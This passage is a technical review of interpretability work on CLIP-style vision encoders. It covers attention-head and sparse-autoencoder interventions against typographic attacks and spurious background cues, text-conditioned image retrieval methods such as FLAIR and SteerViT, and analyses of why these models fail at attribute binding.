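This is the same as decoding the changed code and adding back the SAE's reconstruction error. Setting $s$ to zero removes the feature, and a large $s$ strengthens it. Setting $s$ to zero removes only as much as the latent had encoded, unlike a projection. If a water latent had an activation of 0.7 for the photo of the land bird, switching it off would leave (−0.6, 0.1). If the latent were inactive, nothing would change.

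### Where written words enter the network

In a typographic attack, someone adds a written word to a picture and the model classifies the picture by the word. Captions often repeat words that are visible in the image, so contrastive training presumably rewards the model for reading them. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) pasted the name of a wrong class at a random place on ImageNet-100 pictures, and the accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-L fell from 79.8% to 51.9%.

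Hufe and colleagues trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the pasted word, to find where the word enters the network. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half, and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model. The attention steps raised the accuracy of both probes and the MLP steps tended to lower it, so they looked for the attention heads responsible for adding the word.

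They pasted words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each attention head by how much of the class token's attention to image patches fell on the patches with text. If the class token gives 40% of its attention to itself, 30% to the text and 30% to the rest of the picture, the head's score is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. In a ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy began to rise only after these heads.

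Attention to text doesn't prove that a head passes on the word, so the selection also tests what happens without it:

1. Rank all the heads by their score.
2. Set the next head's output to the class token to zero, along with those of the heads already removed, and measure accuracy on ordinary and attacked pictures.
3. Skip the head if accuracy on attacked pictures does not rise. Otherwise remove it permanently, provided that accuracy on ordinary pictures stays within one point of the original.
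4. Stop when a useful head would break the one-point limit, or after ten skipped heads in a row.

### What the defence gains and costs

The table gives zero-shot accuracy before and after the removal. The blurred-text column shows results for a simpler defence, which uses a text detector to find the words in each attacked picture and then blurs them. The last column shows how well the model reads photographs of single words when given a short list of possible answers.

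| OpenCLIP model | Heads removed | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures | Attacked, text blurred instead | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
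| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

Removing at most a tenth of the heads recovers most of the lost accuracy. The heads were selected on the same kind of attack, but accuracy also rises by 9 to 31 points on three other test sets, made mostly with words on sticky notes. The largest loss on ordinary pictures was 1.7 points, for ViT-L classifying types of aircraft.

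Hufe and colleagues also kept the selected heads but changed how much attention those heads gave to the class token. The more attention the researchers moved from the patches to the class token, the less effective the attack was. This is good evidence that the heads carry the word from the patches into the embedding.

The defence may matter most in medicine. Writing a false label on skin images lowered WhyLesion-CLIP's accuracy on a melanoma test from 84.1% to 62.1%. Removing the model's text heads raised accuracy on the altered images to 81.4% and left accuracy on unaltered images about the same.

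The edited models are worse at reading. ViT-B and ViT-L lost about 30 points on the word test, so they would be a poor choice for finding a shop by its sign. Limiting the drop on ImageNet-100 to one point does not prevent this loss, because classifying ImageNet pictures seldom requires reading.

Blurring gave better protection in all five models and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 0.3 points, but it requires running a text detector on every image. Removing heads adds no computation once someone has chosen them, but it protects only the class token. A language model that receives CLIP's patch vectors can still get the word from them.

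### Finding the text heads without labels

Dyslexify needs class-labeled images because it measures accuracy after each removal. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, from November 2026, instead selects heads by what their features respond to. For each of the last layers, it trains a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a later activation instead of reconstructing its input. The transcoder predicts what the whole attention step adds to the residual stream, but it encodes each head's output separately, so each latent belongs to one head.

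The method then computes the Clarity of each latent, which is the average similarity among the images that activate it most. A latent for Siamese cats has high Clarity because its top images are similar. A latent for lettering has low Clarity because it responds to book covers, watermarks and engraved plaques, which have little in common except the text. The method selects every head whose average Clarity is more than one standard deviation below the average for its layer. It then moves all the class token's attention in those heads to the class token itself.

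A second way of selecting heads uses gradients to estimate how much each latent's activation depends on patches with text. It needs a small set of artificial attacks to choose its threshold. These are average accuracies over five OpenCLIP models:

| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify, run again | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
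| Dyslexify, as first published | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| Heads with low Clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Heads with high text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Low Clarity, suppressed only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

(The last three columns are the sets of attacks made mostly with sticky notes.)

Selecting heads by Clarity beats Dyslexify by a clear margin on Disentangling, which has fewer than 200 pictures. On RTA-100 the advantage over the published Dyslexify results is small, and on PAINT there is none. The average loss is one point, but the largest model loses 3.3 points.

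The last row of the table shows a version that reduces that loss. It records how strong each selected head's output usually is on pictures without text, and suppresses the head only when its output is much stronger than that. This reduced the largest model's loss to 0.4 points, but weakened the protection somewhat. The threshold comes from attacked pictures with known labels, so this version is no longer label-free. It also can't distinguish an attack from a shop sign, since both contain text.

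To check that the choice of heads matters, the researchers also suppressed 20 random sets of heads in each model, each the same size as the selected set. On average, suppressing the random sets changed accuracy on attacked pictures by between −5.1 and +7.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 4 to 12 points. Suppressing the selected heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points on a comparable set of attacked pictures. In the largest model, however, suppressing the best random set raised accuracy by 12.6 points, almost as much as the 12.8 points from suppressing the selected heads.

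Low Clarity is also an indirect sign of text, and it can fail. When the researchers pasted the same five words onto all the pictures used for scoring, the latents' top images shared words. CLIP gave those images high similarity scores, so text latents no longer had low Clarity. In a ViT-B/16, the correlation between a head's score and the benefit of suppressing it fell from 0.61 to 0.17. The correlation stayed at 0.59 when similarity was measured with DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

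Ranking heads by text attribution gave nearly the same order for scrambled letters as for real words. The selected heads therefore respond to the look of writing in general, and suppressing them probably also impairs legitimate reading, although the paper does not measure this.

### Removing the background from Waterbirds

Gandelsman and colleagues raised a ViT-L's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background in Waterbirds from 48% to 73%. They labelled the role of each late attention head by hand, using the texts TextSpan gave for it, then replaced the direct contributions of all the heads they had labelled as location heads with their averages.

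Removing ten random heads also helped. The best of five random sets reached 57.7%, so only the improvement beyond that is clearly due to the labels. The benefit was also smaller in other models:

| OpenCLIP model | Worst combination, before | Location heads removed | Best of five random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

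The background misleads the model only when it conflicts with the bird. For water birds in front of water, it points to the correct answer, so removing background features lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 62.3% in ViT-H and from 86.1% to 80.5% in ViT-B. ViT-L's accuracy on these pictures fell by only one percentage point.

The method relied on people to know that the background was the misleading cue and to decide which heads represented it. Choosing the heads is difficult when a head's texts mix places with other things or suggest no role. Another person might have chosen different heads, and the experiment did not test how much that would change the result.

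### Steering with sparse latents

Steering means changing a model's output by acting on chosen features. Joseph and colleagues measured how well this works for the latents of an SAE trained on OpenAI's ViT-B/32. They set one latent to a high value at every patch, ran the rest of the image encoder, and compared the resulting embedding with 5,000 words. A softmax turned the similarities into probabilities. With $P_I(v)$ and $\tilde P_I(v)$ as the probability of word $v$ for image $I$ before and after the change, the latent's steerability over $n$ images is

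$$S_j=\frac1n\sum_I\sum_v\big(\tilde P_I(v)-P_I(v)\big)^2$$

Because the changes in probability are squared, a latent scores higher when its effect is concentrated on fewer words. If we ignore the words that lose probability, a latent that moves all the probability to one word scores 1. One that spreads it evenly over four words scores 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and one that spreads it evenly over ten scores 0.1. The score does not depend on what the words mean, so a latent that splits the probability evenly between "dog" and "puppy" scores the same as one that splits it evenly between "dog" and "tax".

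Of 12,000 latents sampled from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.1. About 100 of them moved nearly all the probability to one concept, such as "dragon". Others spread it over hundreds of words or had almost no effect. A diffuse effect may also mean that the vocabulary lacks the right word. One latent promoted the related words "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground".

Single neurons were about as likely as SAE latents to be steerable, but the SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had neurons. In samples of a quarter of each, latents could steer the output towards roughly 550 of the 5,000 words and neurons towards about 50. The SAE's larger size accounts for much of this difference.

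The test used an activation of 150, and higher values changed nothing further. At that strength, the latent's direction probably outweighs everything else in the vector. Steerability therefore measures the effect of artificially activating a latent, which may differ from the latent's effect in an ordinary picture.

Joseph and colleagues also switched latents off to improve classification. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to classify gender without relying on blond hair, and on Waterbirds it was to ignore the background. They chose latents that were more active, on average, for pictures with the unwanted cue than for pictures without it, and tuned the required difference on validation data. The table gives accuracy for the worst group, using the best layer and SAE.

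| Task | No change | Strict selection | Relaxed selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% | 36.6% |

The strict selection required latents to improve both overall and worst-group accuracy on the validation data, while the relaxed selection let accuracy on other groups fall by up to 4%. On CelebA, the chosen latents helped at every layer and random latents had almost no effect, so the improvement there is convincing. The gain from strict selection on Waterbirds is unconvincing because it is the best result from 36 combinations of layer and SAE, most of which changed nothing.

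Switching off 495 latents in the last layer, about 1% of the dictionary, made the model more resistant to typographic attacks. Accuracy rose from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT and from 54% to 79% on Disentangling, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that adds a trained token to the text prompts, did about as well. The two methods can be combined because one changes the image encoder and the other changes the prompts, and together they reached 88% on Disentangling.

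### Borrowing features from a language model

Visual latents are hard to name, while public SAEs for language models already come with labels. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, use those labels for images. Their method, VISTA, from May 2026, connects a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model through a trained linear map. Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training penalises the error of the language model's SAE when it reconstructs the image vectors:

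$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l)-e^l\rVert^2$$

Here $e^l$ is an image vector after layer $l$ of the language model, and $L$ is the set of layers with this penalty. A low error means the text dictionary can describe the image vectors, so its labels and directions should apply to them. To remove a cat from the model's description, one subtracts a multiple of the "cat" direction at the patches that show the cat. To replace it with a dog, one adds the "dog" direction there.

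Kravets and colleagues tested this on 100 COCO photographs, with the small language model Gemma-2-2B. Another language model gave each new description 2 points if the change worked and the rest was accurate, 1 if the change worked but the description added things not in the picture, and 0 if the change failed. They compared their method with two others that steer inside CLIP, using the visual SAEs of Pach and colleagues and of Lim and colleagues.

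| Method | Image encoder | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Same steering, trained without the SAE penalty | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Visual SAE of Pach and colleagues, whole image | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| PatchSAE of Lim and colleagues, object's patches | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |

VISTA clearly needs the SAE penalty, but it works well only with DINOv2, which isn't a contrastive image-text model. With CLIP, both visual SAEs did better than VISTA. The reported gains of 35% and 47% over earlier methods compare VISTA on DINOv2 with those methods on CLIP, so they reflect the difference in encoder as well as in method.

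This is probably because CLIP's patch vectors do not reliably describe their own patches. When a text latent matched an object in the picture, the patch that activated it most was inside the object's bounding box 92.7% of the time with DINOv2 and 20.1% with CLIP. Changing the patches that show the cat therefore often misses the vectors that represent the cat.

With DINOv2, removal took the object out of the description but also added something false in 49 of the 100 photographs. When a cat was removed from a couch, the model described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf sitting there. Subtracting a direction gives the language model no information about what is behind the cat, so it fills the gap with something plausible.

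### Features with several uses

Many side effects arise because one component serves several tasks. Madasu and colleagues' pruning test showed that location heads also help a model recognise countries, so a model corrected for Waterbirds would probably be less useful for sorting travel pictures.

In the ViT-B/16 that the label-free study examined, some text heads apparently also respond to borders in general. The ranking of heads by text attribution predicted the benefit of suppressing them nearly as well when the pictures had a blank border instead of text. In the larger ViT-H/14, a blank border worked much less well than text.

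### Readable latents with little effect

A latent can also have a clear meaning without being useful for control. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* reports an example from InternVL3.5, a language model with its own image encoder. Some of the encoder's latents responded to typewriter keys, stamped metal and engraved bottles, and gradients traced their activation to the lettering. Yet setting the outputs of the selected text heads to zero changed the number of correct answers about attacked pictures by at most 3 out of 3,166.

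The image encoder passes all its patch vectors to the language model, so the written word may still influence the answer through other heads. The selection of heads was also unstable. When the researchers retrained the dictionaries, the two sets of heads in the deepest selected layer overlapped by only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. In Gemma 3, the same procedure raised accuracy by about one point, but choosing heads at random worked equally well on the easy and medium questions.

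In tests on LLaVA, Kulkarni and colleagues also found that clearly labeled latents did not always give control over the output. The images that most activate a latent show what it responds to, but measuring its effect on the output requires an intervention, because that effect depends on how later layers use the latent.

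## Directing the image encoder with a text query

Switching off a head or a latent changes every image vector in the same way, whatever the user is looking for. A text query could instead control which parts of a picture the vector emphasises for each search. A standard dual encoder can't do this because its image encoder receives only the picture, so it produces the same vector for every query.

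### Why adding the text vector doesn't help

Suppose someone has a photograph of a kitchen with a fruit bowl in the corner and wants to find other kitchens with fruit bowls. The photograph's vector mostly represents the kitchen because training captions usually name the main subject. A search with this vector finds similar kitchens, with or without a fruit bowl.

An obvious remedy is to add the embedding of "a fruit bowl" to every image vector. Let $x$ be the vector of the user's photograph, $x'$ that of a candidate and $y$ that of the text, all of length one. The cosine similarity after the addition is

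$$\frac{1+x\cdot x'+x\cdot y+x'\cdot y}{\sqrt{2+2\,x\cdot y}\;\sqrt{2+2\,x'\cdot y}}$$

A candidate with a fruit bowl should have a higher $x'\cdot y$, which raises both the numerator and the denominator. For images that are already similar, the two effects nearly cancel. In an invented example, the user's photograph has a similarity of 0.24 with the text. One candidate has no fruit bowl and has similarities of 0.80 with the photograph and 0.20 with the text. Another has a fruit bowl and similarities of 0.79 and 0.24. Their numerators are 2.24 and 2.27, but their final scores are 0.918 and 0.915, so the candidate without a fruit bowl still ranks first.

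The addition also can't recover anything the image encoder left out. If the fruit bowl barely affected $x'$, then $x'\cdot y$ is about the same with and without it.

### Selecting from what the encoder has computed

One option is to let the text select from the final embedding. Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *TEVI*, encode this embedding with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and train a small network to turn a caption $q$ into a mask $m_q$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each latent. The edited image vector is

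$$x_q=W_{\text{dec}}\,(z\odot m_q)+b$$

where $z$ is the image's code, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b$ are the SAE's decoder and offset. The image encoder and the SAE stay frozen, while the text encoder receives some further training.

A mask can only weaken latents, but this is enough to bring out a minor feature. If a picture has a kitchen latent at 0.8 and a fruit-bowl latent at 0.1, and the mask multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, they become 0.08 and 0.1. The fruit-bowl latent is now stronger, and it stays stronger after rescaling to length one (ignoring the offset). But if the fruit-bowl latent was inactive, no mask can restore it. The SAE keeps only the 128 strongest latents, so it may drop the latent for a small object before the mask is applied.

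To test the mask, Mahajan and colleagues took photographs whose captions named two objects and edited each image's vector twice, targeting a different object each time. The edited vector was closer to the target object than to the other one 79.4% of the time. When they applied a mask directly to the embedding's coordinates, without an SAE, the figure was 55.6%, little better than the 50% expected by chance. In searches that used an image as the query, however, the edit made the other object matter less without making the target matter more.

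The results on ordinary retrieval support the method less strongly. On COCO, the edited model ranked a correct caption first 36.3% of the time, up from 33.0%, but the mask without an SAE did equally well. In a separate comparison, training the text encoder for longer scored 35.6%, nearly the same as the full method's 35.7%. All these models were trained on 12 million image-text pairs, and Mahajan and colleagues say that extending the method to models trained on billions remains a challenge.

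Text can also enter one step earlier, when the model combines its patch vectors into one. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *FLAIR*, replace the usual pooling with an attention step that depends on the text:

$$v_{i,j}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{t_jW_q\,(V_iW_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V_iW_v$$

Here $V_i$ holds the final patch vectors of image $i$, $t_j$ is the embedding of text $j$, $d$ is the embedding's dimension, and the $W$ matrices are learned. For the text "a fruit bowl", most of the weight can go to the few patches that show one. The model also adds a patch vector of zeros, which can receive the weight when the text is unrelated to the image.

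Training such a model requires care in choosing the wrong pairs, because the image vector contains information from a caption. FLAIR pools image $i$ with a wrong caption $j$ and compares the result with caption $j$. If training compares it with the image's own caption $i$ instead, the model can detect a wrong pair from the difference between the two captions, without using the picture. When Xiao and colleagues tried this, the training loss fell to zero, but the right match came first in 0.0% of COCO searches. Mahajan and colleagues also needed to edit images with wrong captions during training. Without this, their model ranked a right caption first only 10.3% of the time on COCO.

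Xiao and colleagues trained FLAIR from scratch on 30 million images with long machine-written descriptions. Given a COCO caption, it ranked the right photograph first 53.3% of the time, compared with 47.2% for a SigLIP model trained on far more data. The descriptions account for much of this advantage. In a smaller experiment on three million images, the rate was 28.3% with SigLIP's standard training, 35.0% when each image had several varied captions, and 37.7% when the model also pooled patches according to the text. FLAIR is weaker at classification, scoring 56.6% on ImageNet compared with 70.2% for an OpenCLIP model of the same size trained on two billion image-text pairs.

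### Changing what the encoder computes

Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, bring the text into the encoder itself. Their method, SteerViT, from April 2026, adds a cross-attention step to every other layer of a frozen Vision Transformer. In cross-attention, each patch computes weights over the words of the query, not over other patches, and receives a weighted mix of their vectors. The words come from RoBERTa, a separate language model that also stays frozen. If $Z^{(\ell)}$ holds the patch vectors at layer $\ell$ and $\hat Z^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the cross-attention, the update is

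$$Z^{(\ell+1)}=Z^{(\ell)}+\tanh(\alpha_\ell)\,\hat Z^{(\ell)}$$

The gate $\alpha_\ell$ is a single learned number per added step that starts at zero. Since $\tanh(0)=0$, the added steps contribute nothing at first, so the model gives exactly the same output as the original even though the cross-attention weights start at random values. Training can still move $\alpha_\ell$ away from zero because $\tanh$ has a slope of 1 there, so changing $\alpha_\ell$ changes the loss. The cross-attention weights get no gradient until $\alpha_\ell$ moves. Removing the gate lowered performance on several tests.

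After training, one can also multiply all the gates by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0 restores the original encoder. Ruthardt and colleagues found that a factor of about 0.6 best balanced following the text with keeping general image quality.

The training task is to predict which patches show what a phrase describes. The class token is not part of the added cross-attention, so the text affects it only through the frozen attention steps, which mix in the changed patch vectors. To test this, Ruthardt and colleagues joined four photographs into a collage and measured how well the class token's attention matched the outline of a named object. The score was 14.3% for the original DINOv2 and 50.2% with the text query. DINOv2, which they used for most of their experiments, is not a contrastive image-text model.

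### Finding a small object in a familiar scene

Their main test, CORE (conditional retrieval), resembles the search for kitchens with fruit bowls. They took 100 photographs of each of six kinds of scene, such as kitchens, parks and streets. An image editor then made five versions of each photograph, each with a different object added, which gave 500 pictures of each kind of scene. The added objects included a bottle of olive oil in a kitchen and a zebra in a street.

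Each search starts from one edited picture and looks for another picture of the same kind of scene with the same added object. The search excludes all five versions of the starting photograph, so 99 of the 495 candidates are correct and a random choice is right 20% of the time. The model gets the same description of the object with every picture, so copying the description into the image vector can't help distinguish the candidates.

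These are the averages over the six scenes. In the last column, the description names a different object from the one to be found.

| Model | Right description | Wrong description |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, which takes no text | 43.7% | – |
| SigLIP, text vector added | 38.3% | 38.2% |
| CLIP, text vector added | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| FLAIR | 81.3% | 51.9% |
| SteerViT on DINOv2 | 96.0% | 47.7% |

Adding the text vector to CLIP's or SigLIP's image vector improved the result by only 0.02%, and using the wrong text did no noticeable harm. With a wrong description, SteerViT lost 48.3 points and FLAIR lost 29.4, so their high scores depend on the text's content and not merely on extra training.

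However, the comparison leaves out the most natural use of CLIP here, ranking the candidates by their similarity to the description and ignoring the starting picture. Adding vectors fails in this test, but we don't know how well an ordinary text search would do. The edited objects may also look more alike than real ones, because the same image editor drew them all.

GeneCIS, a test with unedited photographs, addresses the second concern. Each search has 15 candidates, and the right one must match both the scene and the named object. The others may show the right scene without the object, or the object in a different scene. SteerViT ranked the right picture first 25.4% of the time, compared with 9.6% for DINOv2 and 18.7% for a method designed for this test. Text queries therefore help with real photographs too, but the score is much lower than the 96.0% on CORE.

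### Results with a contrastive backbone

Ruthardt and colleagues also applied their method to SigLIP. They compared it with a version that adds trained cross-attention only after the last layer. These are the CORE results:

| Image encoder | No text | Trained cross-attention after the last layer | Cross-attention inside the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 43.7% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| SigLIP | 38.3% | 75.4% | 91.3% |

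In this table, trained cross-attention works well even after the last layer, especially with DINOv2, and only plain addition fails. This contradicts the paper's claim that text introduced after encoding can't steer frozen features. Where the text enters matters more for SigLIP, which gains 15.9 points when the text is moved inside the encoder. This may be because SigLIP's last layers discard more detail about small objects, so the text has to enter before those layers.

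Adding the text early also helps more when the query is detailed. PODS tests whether a model can tell one particular object, such as someone's own mug, from similar ones. With a full description of the object, SteerViT on DINOv2 scored 58.1 out of 100, against 36.6 when the text was added after the last layer. With only a general word such as "mug", the two scored 27.9 and 26.5. SteerViT on SigLIP, a contrastive encoder, scored only 27.4 on PODS, so the strong results with detailed descriptions don't carry over to it.

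None of these tests compares the steered SigLIP vectors with captions, so it is unclear whether they still work with SigLIP's own text encoder. There is some reason to expect that they do, because the steered vectors moved away from the original ones in the middle layers but came back towards them in the last few layers.

### What each query costs

Training SteerViT requires images with the region that each phrase describes already marked. Ruthardt and colleagues used 2.28 million phrases for 162,000 images, and a segmentation model drew some of the outlines from simpler boxes. Less data may be enough for simple queries, because a model trained on a quarter of it still scored 95.3% on CORE. Training took about 84 hours of computing on an H100 GPU.

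Searching is the larger problem, because a stored SteerViT vector is valid for only one query. A photo service with ten million pictures would have to run the encoder on all of them again for each new query. That takes about 134 billion arithmetic operations per picture, while an ordinary dual encoder only has to compare two vectors of 768 numbers, which takes about 1,500. The service can keep its old index for ordinary searches, because closing the gates restores the original encoder, but it can't build a reusable index of steered vectors.

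Methods that bring in the text later can reuse more of the work already done on each picture. FLAIR needs only a new pooling step for each pair of picture and query, provided that the service stores all the patch vectors. Mahajan and colleagues' method needs only the final embedding, and they reduce the work further by editing only the embeddings of the ten best results from an ordinary search. That search can still use the index, but the method can't recover a picture that the search missed, and a miss is likely when the object is small.

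*Query-Adaptive Recurrent Tokenization* (Balaji, Gopinath and colleagues, October 2026) reduces the computation by storing the patch vectors of a frozen SigLIP 2 and running only a smaller network for each query. This network selects the patches relevant to the text and summarises them in 2 to 32 vectors, adding vectors until it can reconstruct the selected patches well enough. For retrieval, it averages these vectors into one.

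On CORE, this raised accuracy from 68.5% for plain SigLIP 2 to 92.0%. Accuracy was 79.7% when the network used all the patches instead of only the relevant ones, so selecting patches matters a good deal. Balaji and colleagues' method scored slightly higher than the SigLIP version of SteerViT but lower than the DINOv2 version, which reached 96.0%, although they report that their method beats SteerViT on this test. On GeneCIS, their method ranked the right picture first only 13 to 15% of the time, depending on how strictly it selected patches.

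Saving this computation requires far more storage. Each picture has 729 patch vectors of 1,152 numbers, which take up about 1.7 megabytes at the precision used. Ten million pictures would need about 17 terabytes, compared with 23 gigabytes for one such vector per picture. The smaller network still has to process every stored picture for each new query, and its training depends on about two million phrases matched to image regions.

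## Why the models confuse which attribute belongs to which object

Given a picture of a red car and a blue dog, CLIP scores "a blue car and a red dog" about as high as the correct caption. Researchers call the ability to represent which attribute or role belongs to which object binding. They measure it with the swap test, in which a model gets one image and two captions that differ only in which attribute goes with which object. If $x$ is the image embedding, $y$ the embedding of the correct caption and $y'$ that of the swapped one, the model passes when the margin

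$$M=x\cdot(y-y')$$

is positive. Guessing gives 50%.

In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran such tests on photographs and concluded that CLIP often treats a caption as a bag of words, an unordered collection that doesn't link "red" to any particular object. Their benchmark, ARO, alters captions by swapping attributes between objects, swapping the two sides of a relation ("a man on a horse" becomes "a horse on a man"), or shuffling word order. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports that a CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right caption for 63% of attribute swaps and 63% of relation swaps. It preferred the original word order for 60% of Flickr30K captions and 48% of COCO captions.

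Attribute-swap tests that use photographs are easier than they should be, because "green grass and a brown horse" is more plausible than "brown grass and a green horse" whatever the picture shows. Many of the shuffled captions are also ungrammatical, so a language model could reject them without the image. SugarCrepe, a later benchmark, uses fluent wrong captions instead, and the same CLIP model got 62% of its swaps right.

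### Binding within images and within captions

Artificial scenes remove these clues. CLEVR shows rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders in various colours, and PUG:SPAR shows rendered animals with various attributes. In PUG:SPAR, an attribute also reveals whether the animal is on the left or the right, so Koishigarina and colleagues made PUG:SPARE, a version without this clue.

They then asked whether each encoder on its own represents which attribute belongs to which object. For each object, such as the cube, they trained one linear probe to predict its colour from image embeddings and another to predict it from caption embeddings. They tested the probes on scenes with object-attribute pairings that were absent from the training data.

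| Data set | Swap test | Probe on images | Probe on captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56% | 96% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% |

The paper compares the CLEVR probes with random guessing among eight colours, which is right 12% of the time. A fairer baseline is 50%, because a probe that could detect only which two colours are in the scene would still be right half the time. The probes' accuracy is far above both baselines.

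One control is less convincing because its encoders were not true bags of words. The researchers trained these new encoders to indicate which attributes are present without linking them to objects, but probes on the encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for captions. Both scores exceed 50%, so the encoders still carried some information about binding.

As the number of objects in the scene increased, the probes' accuracy stayed above 80% for captions but fell from about 90% to about 60% for images. Another experiment used pictures crowded with green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained one red sphere. The red sphere differed from the other objects only in its combination of colour and shape. A linear classifier trained on the image embeddings detected it more than 80% of the time in scenes with up to 35 objects, while text prompts did no better than chance.

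Both encoders therefore represent binding, at least in simple scenes, but in directions that don't match. The probes' weights for images and for captions had a cosine similarity of only 0.20 on CLEVR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE. (Lee and colleagues found a milder mismatch for single objects.)

### A linear correction

If the mismatch is only a matter of direction, a single matrix might fix it. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders frozen and replaced the similarity $x\cdot y$ with

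$$x\cdot(Ay)$$

where $A$ is a learned 768 by 768 matrix that starts as the identity. They trained it with the contrastive loss and added a swapped version of every caption to the batch as another wrong answer. A wrong caption made this close to the right one is called a hard negative.

Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on the CLEVR test scenes (the uncorrected score differs slightly from the one in the table) and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. The correct caption ranked first among all captions in the PUG:SPARE test 90% of the time, up from 6%. The cosine similarity between the two sets of probe weights increased to between 0.65 and 0.78.

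A photo service could use this correction without recomputing any stored image embeddings. But the researchers trained and tested the matrix on the same kind of scene, with few objects and attributes. When they trained another matrix on COCO for a ViT-B/32, accuracy rose from 63% to 82% on ARO's relation swaps and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps, but only from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribute swaps. Ordinary retrieval on COCO also improved, so part of these gains may come from adapting to COCO's captions. Single-object classification became slightly worse.

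### An argument that binding is impossible

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that no training could solve the problem. They assume that the encoders can place every image and text anywhere on the unit sphere, and list the conditions an ideal placement must meet. A picture of a car and a dog must be more similar to "car" and to "dog" than to any absent object. Two pictures of one object with different attributes must be more similar to each other than to a picture of another object. A picture of a red car and a blue dog must not have the same embedding as a picture of a blue car and a red dog.

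The argument has two steps. The first, the superposition lemma, says that the embedding of a picture with two objects must point in the direction of the sum of their separate embeddings. The second says that an attribute shifts an object's embedding by a small amount in the direction of the attribute's text embedding. If $i(x)$ is the embedding of object $x$ and $t(a)$ that of attribute $a$, then object $x$ with attribute $a$ is at $c\,i(x)+p\,t(a)$, where $c$ is slightly below 1 and $p$ is a small number. Adding two such objects gives

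$$c\,\big(i(x)+i(y)\big)+p\,t(a)+q\,t(b)$$

which is the same whichever object has which attribute. The two pictures then share an embedding, and binding is lost.

The superposition lemma does not follow from the conditions, because they are inequalities that many placements can satisfy. Kang and colleagues replace them with one quantity to maximise, the picture's similarity to the two objects it shows minus its similarity to all the others. Suppose that "car", "dog" and "tree" have the embeddings (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and that the picture of the red car and blue dog is at (0.70, 0.70, 0, 0.14) and the swapped scene at (0.70, 0.70, 0, −0.14). Both pictures have a similarity of 0.70 to "car" and "dog" and 0 to "tree", as required, yet their similarity to each other is 0.96, not 1. If each caption has the same vector as its picture, a picture's similarity to the right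 caption is 0.04 higher than its similarity to the swapped one. At a logit scale of 100, that difference gives the right caption a probability of 98%.

The lemma can fail even for the quantity it maximises. The proof assumes that the embeddings of all the objects add up to roughly zero, because random vectors in many dimensions point in all directions. The average of such vectors is close to zero, but a hundred perpendicular unit vectors have a sum of length 10. The best position for a picture of two of these objects then points mostly away from the 98 absent ones, and its cosine with the sum of the two present ones is only 0.14.

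The second step assumes that "red" shifts every object in the same direction. An encoder that shifted cars and dogs differently would produce different sums for the two pictures. Kang and colleagues argue that their result still holds when the shift includes a random error, but their binding condition only requires the similarity between the two pictures to be below 1, and any difference between the sums would meet it.

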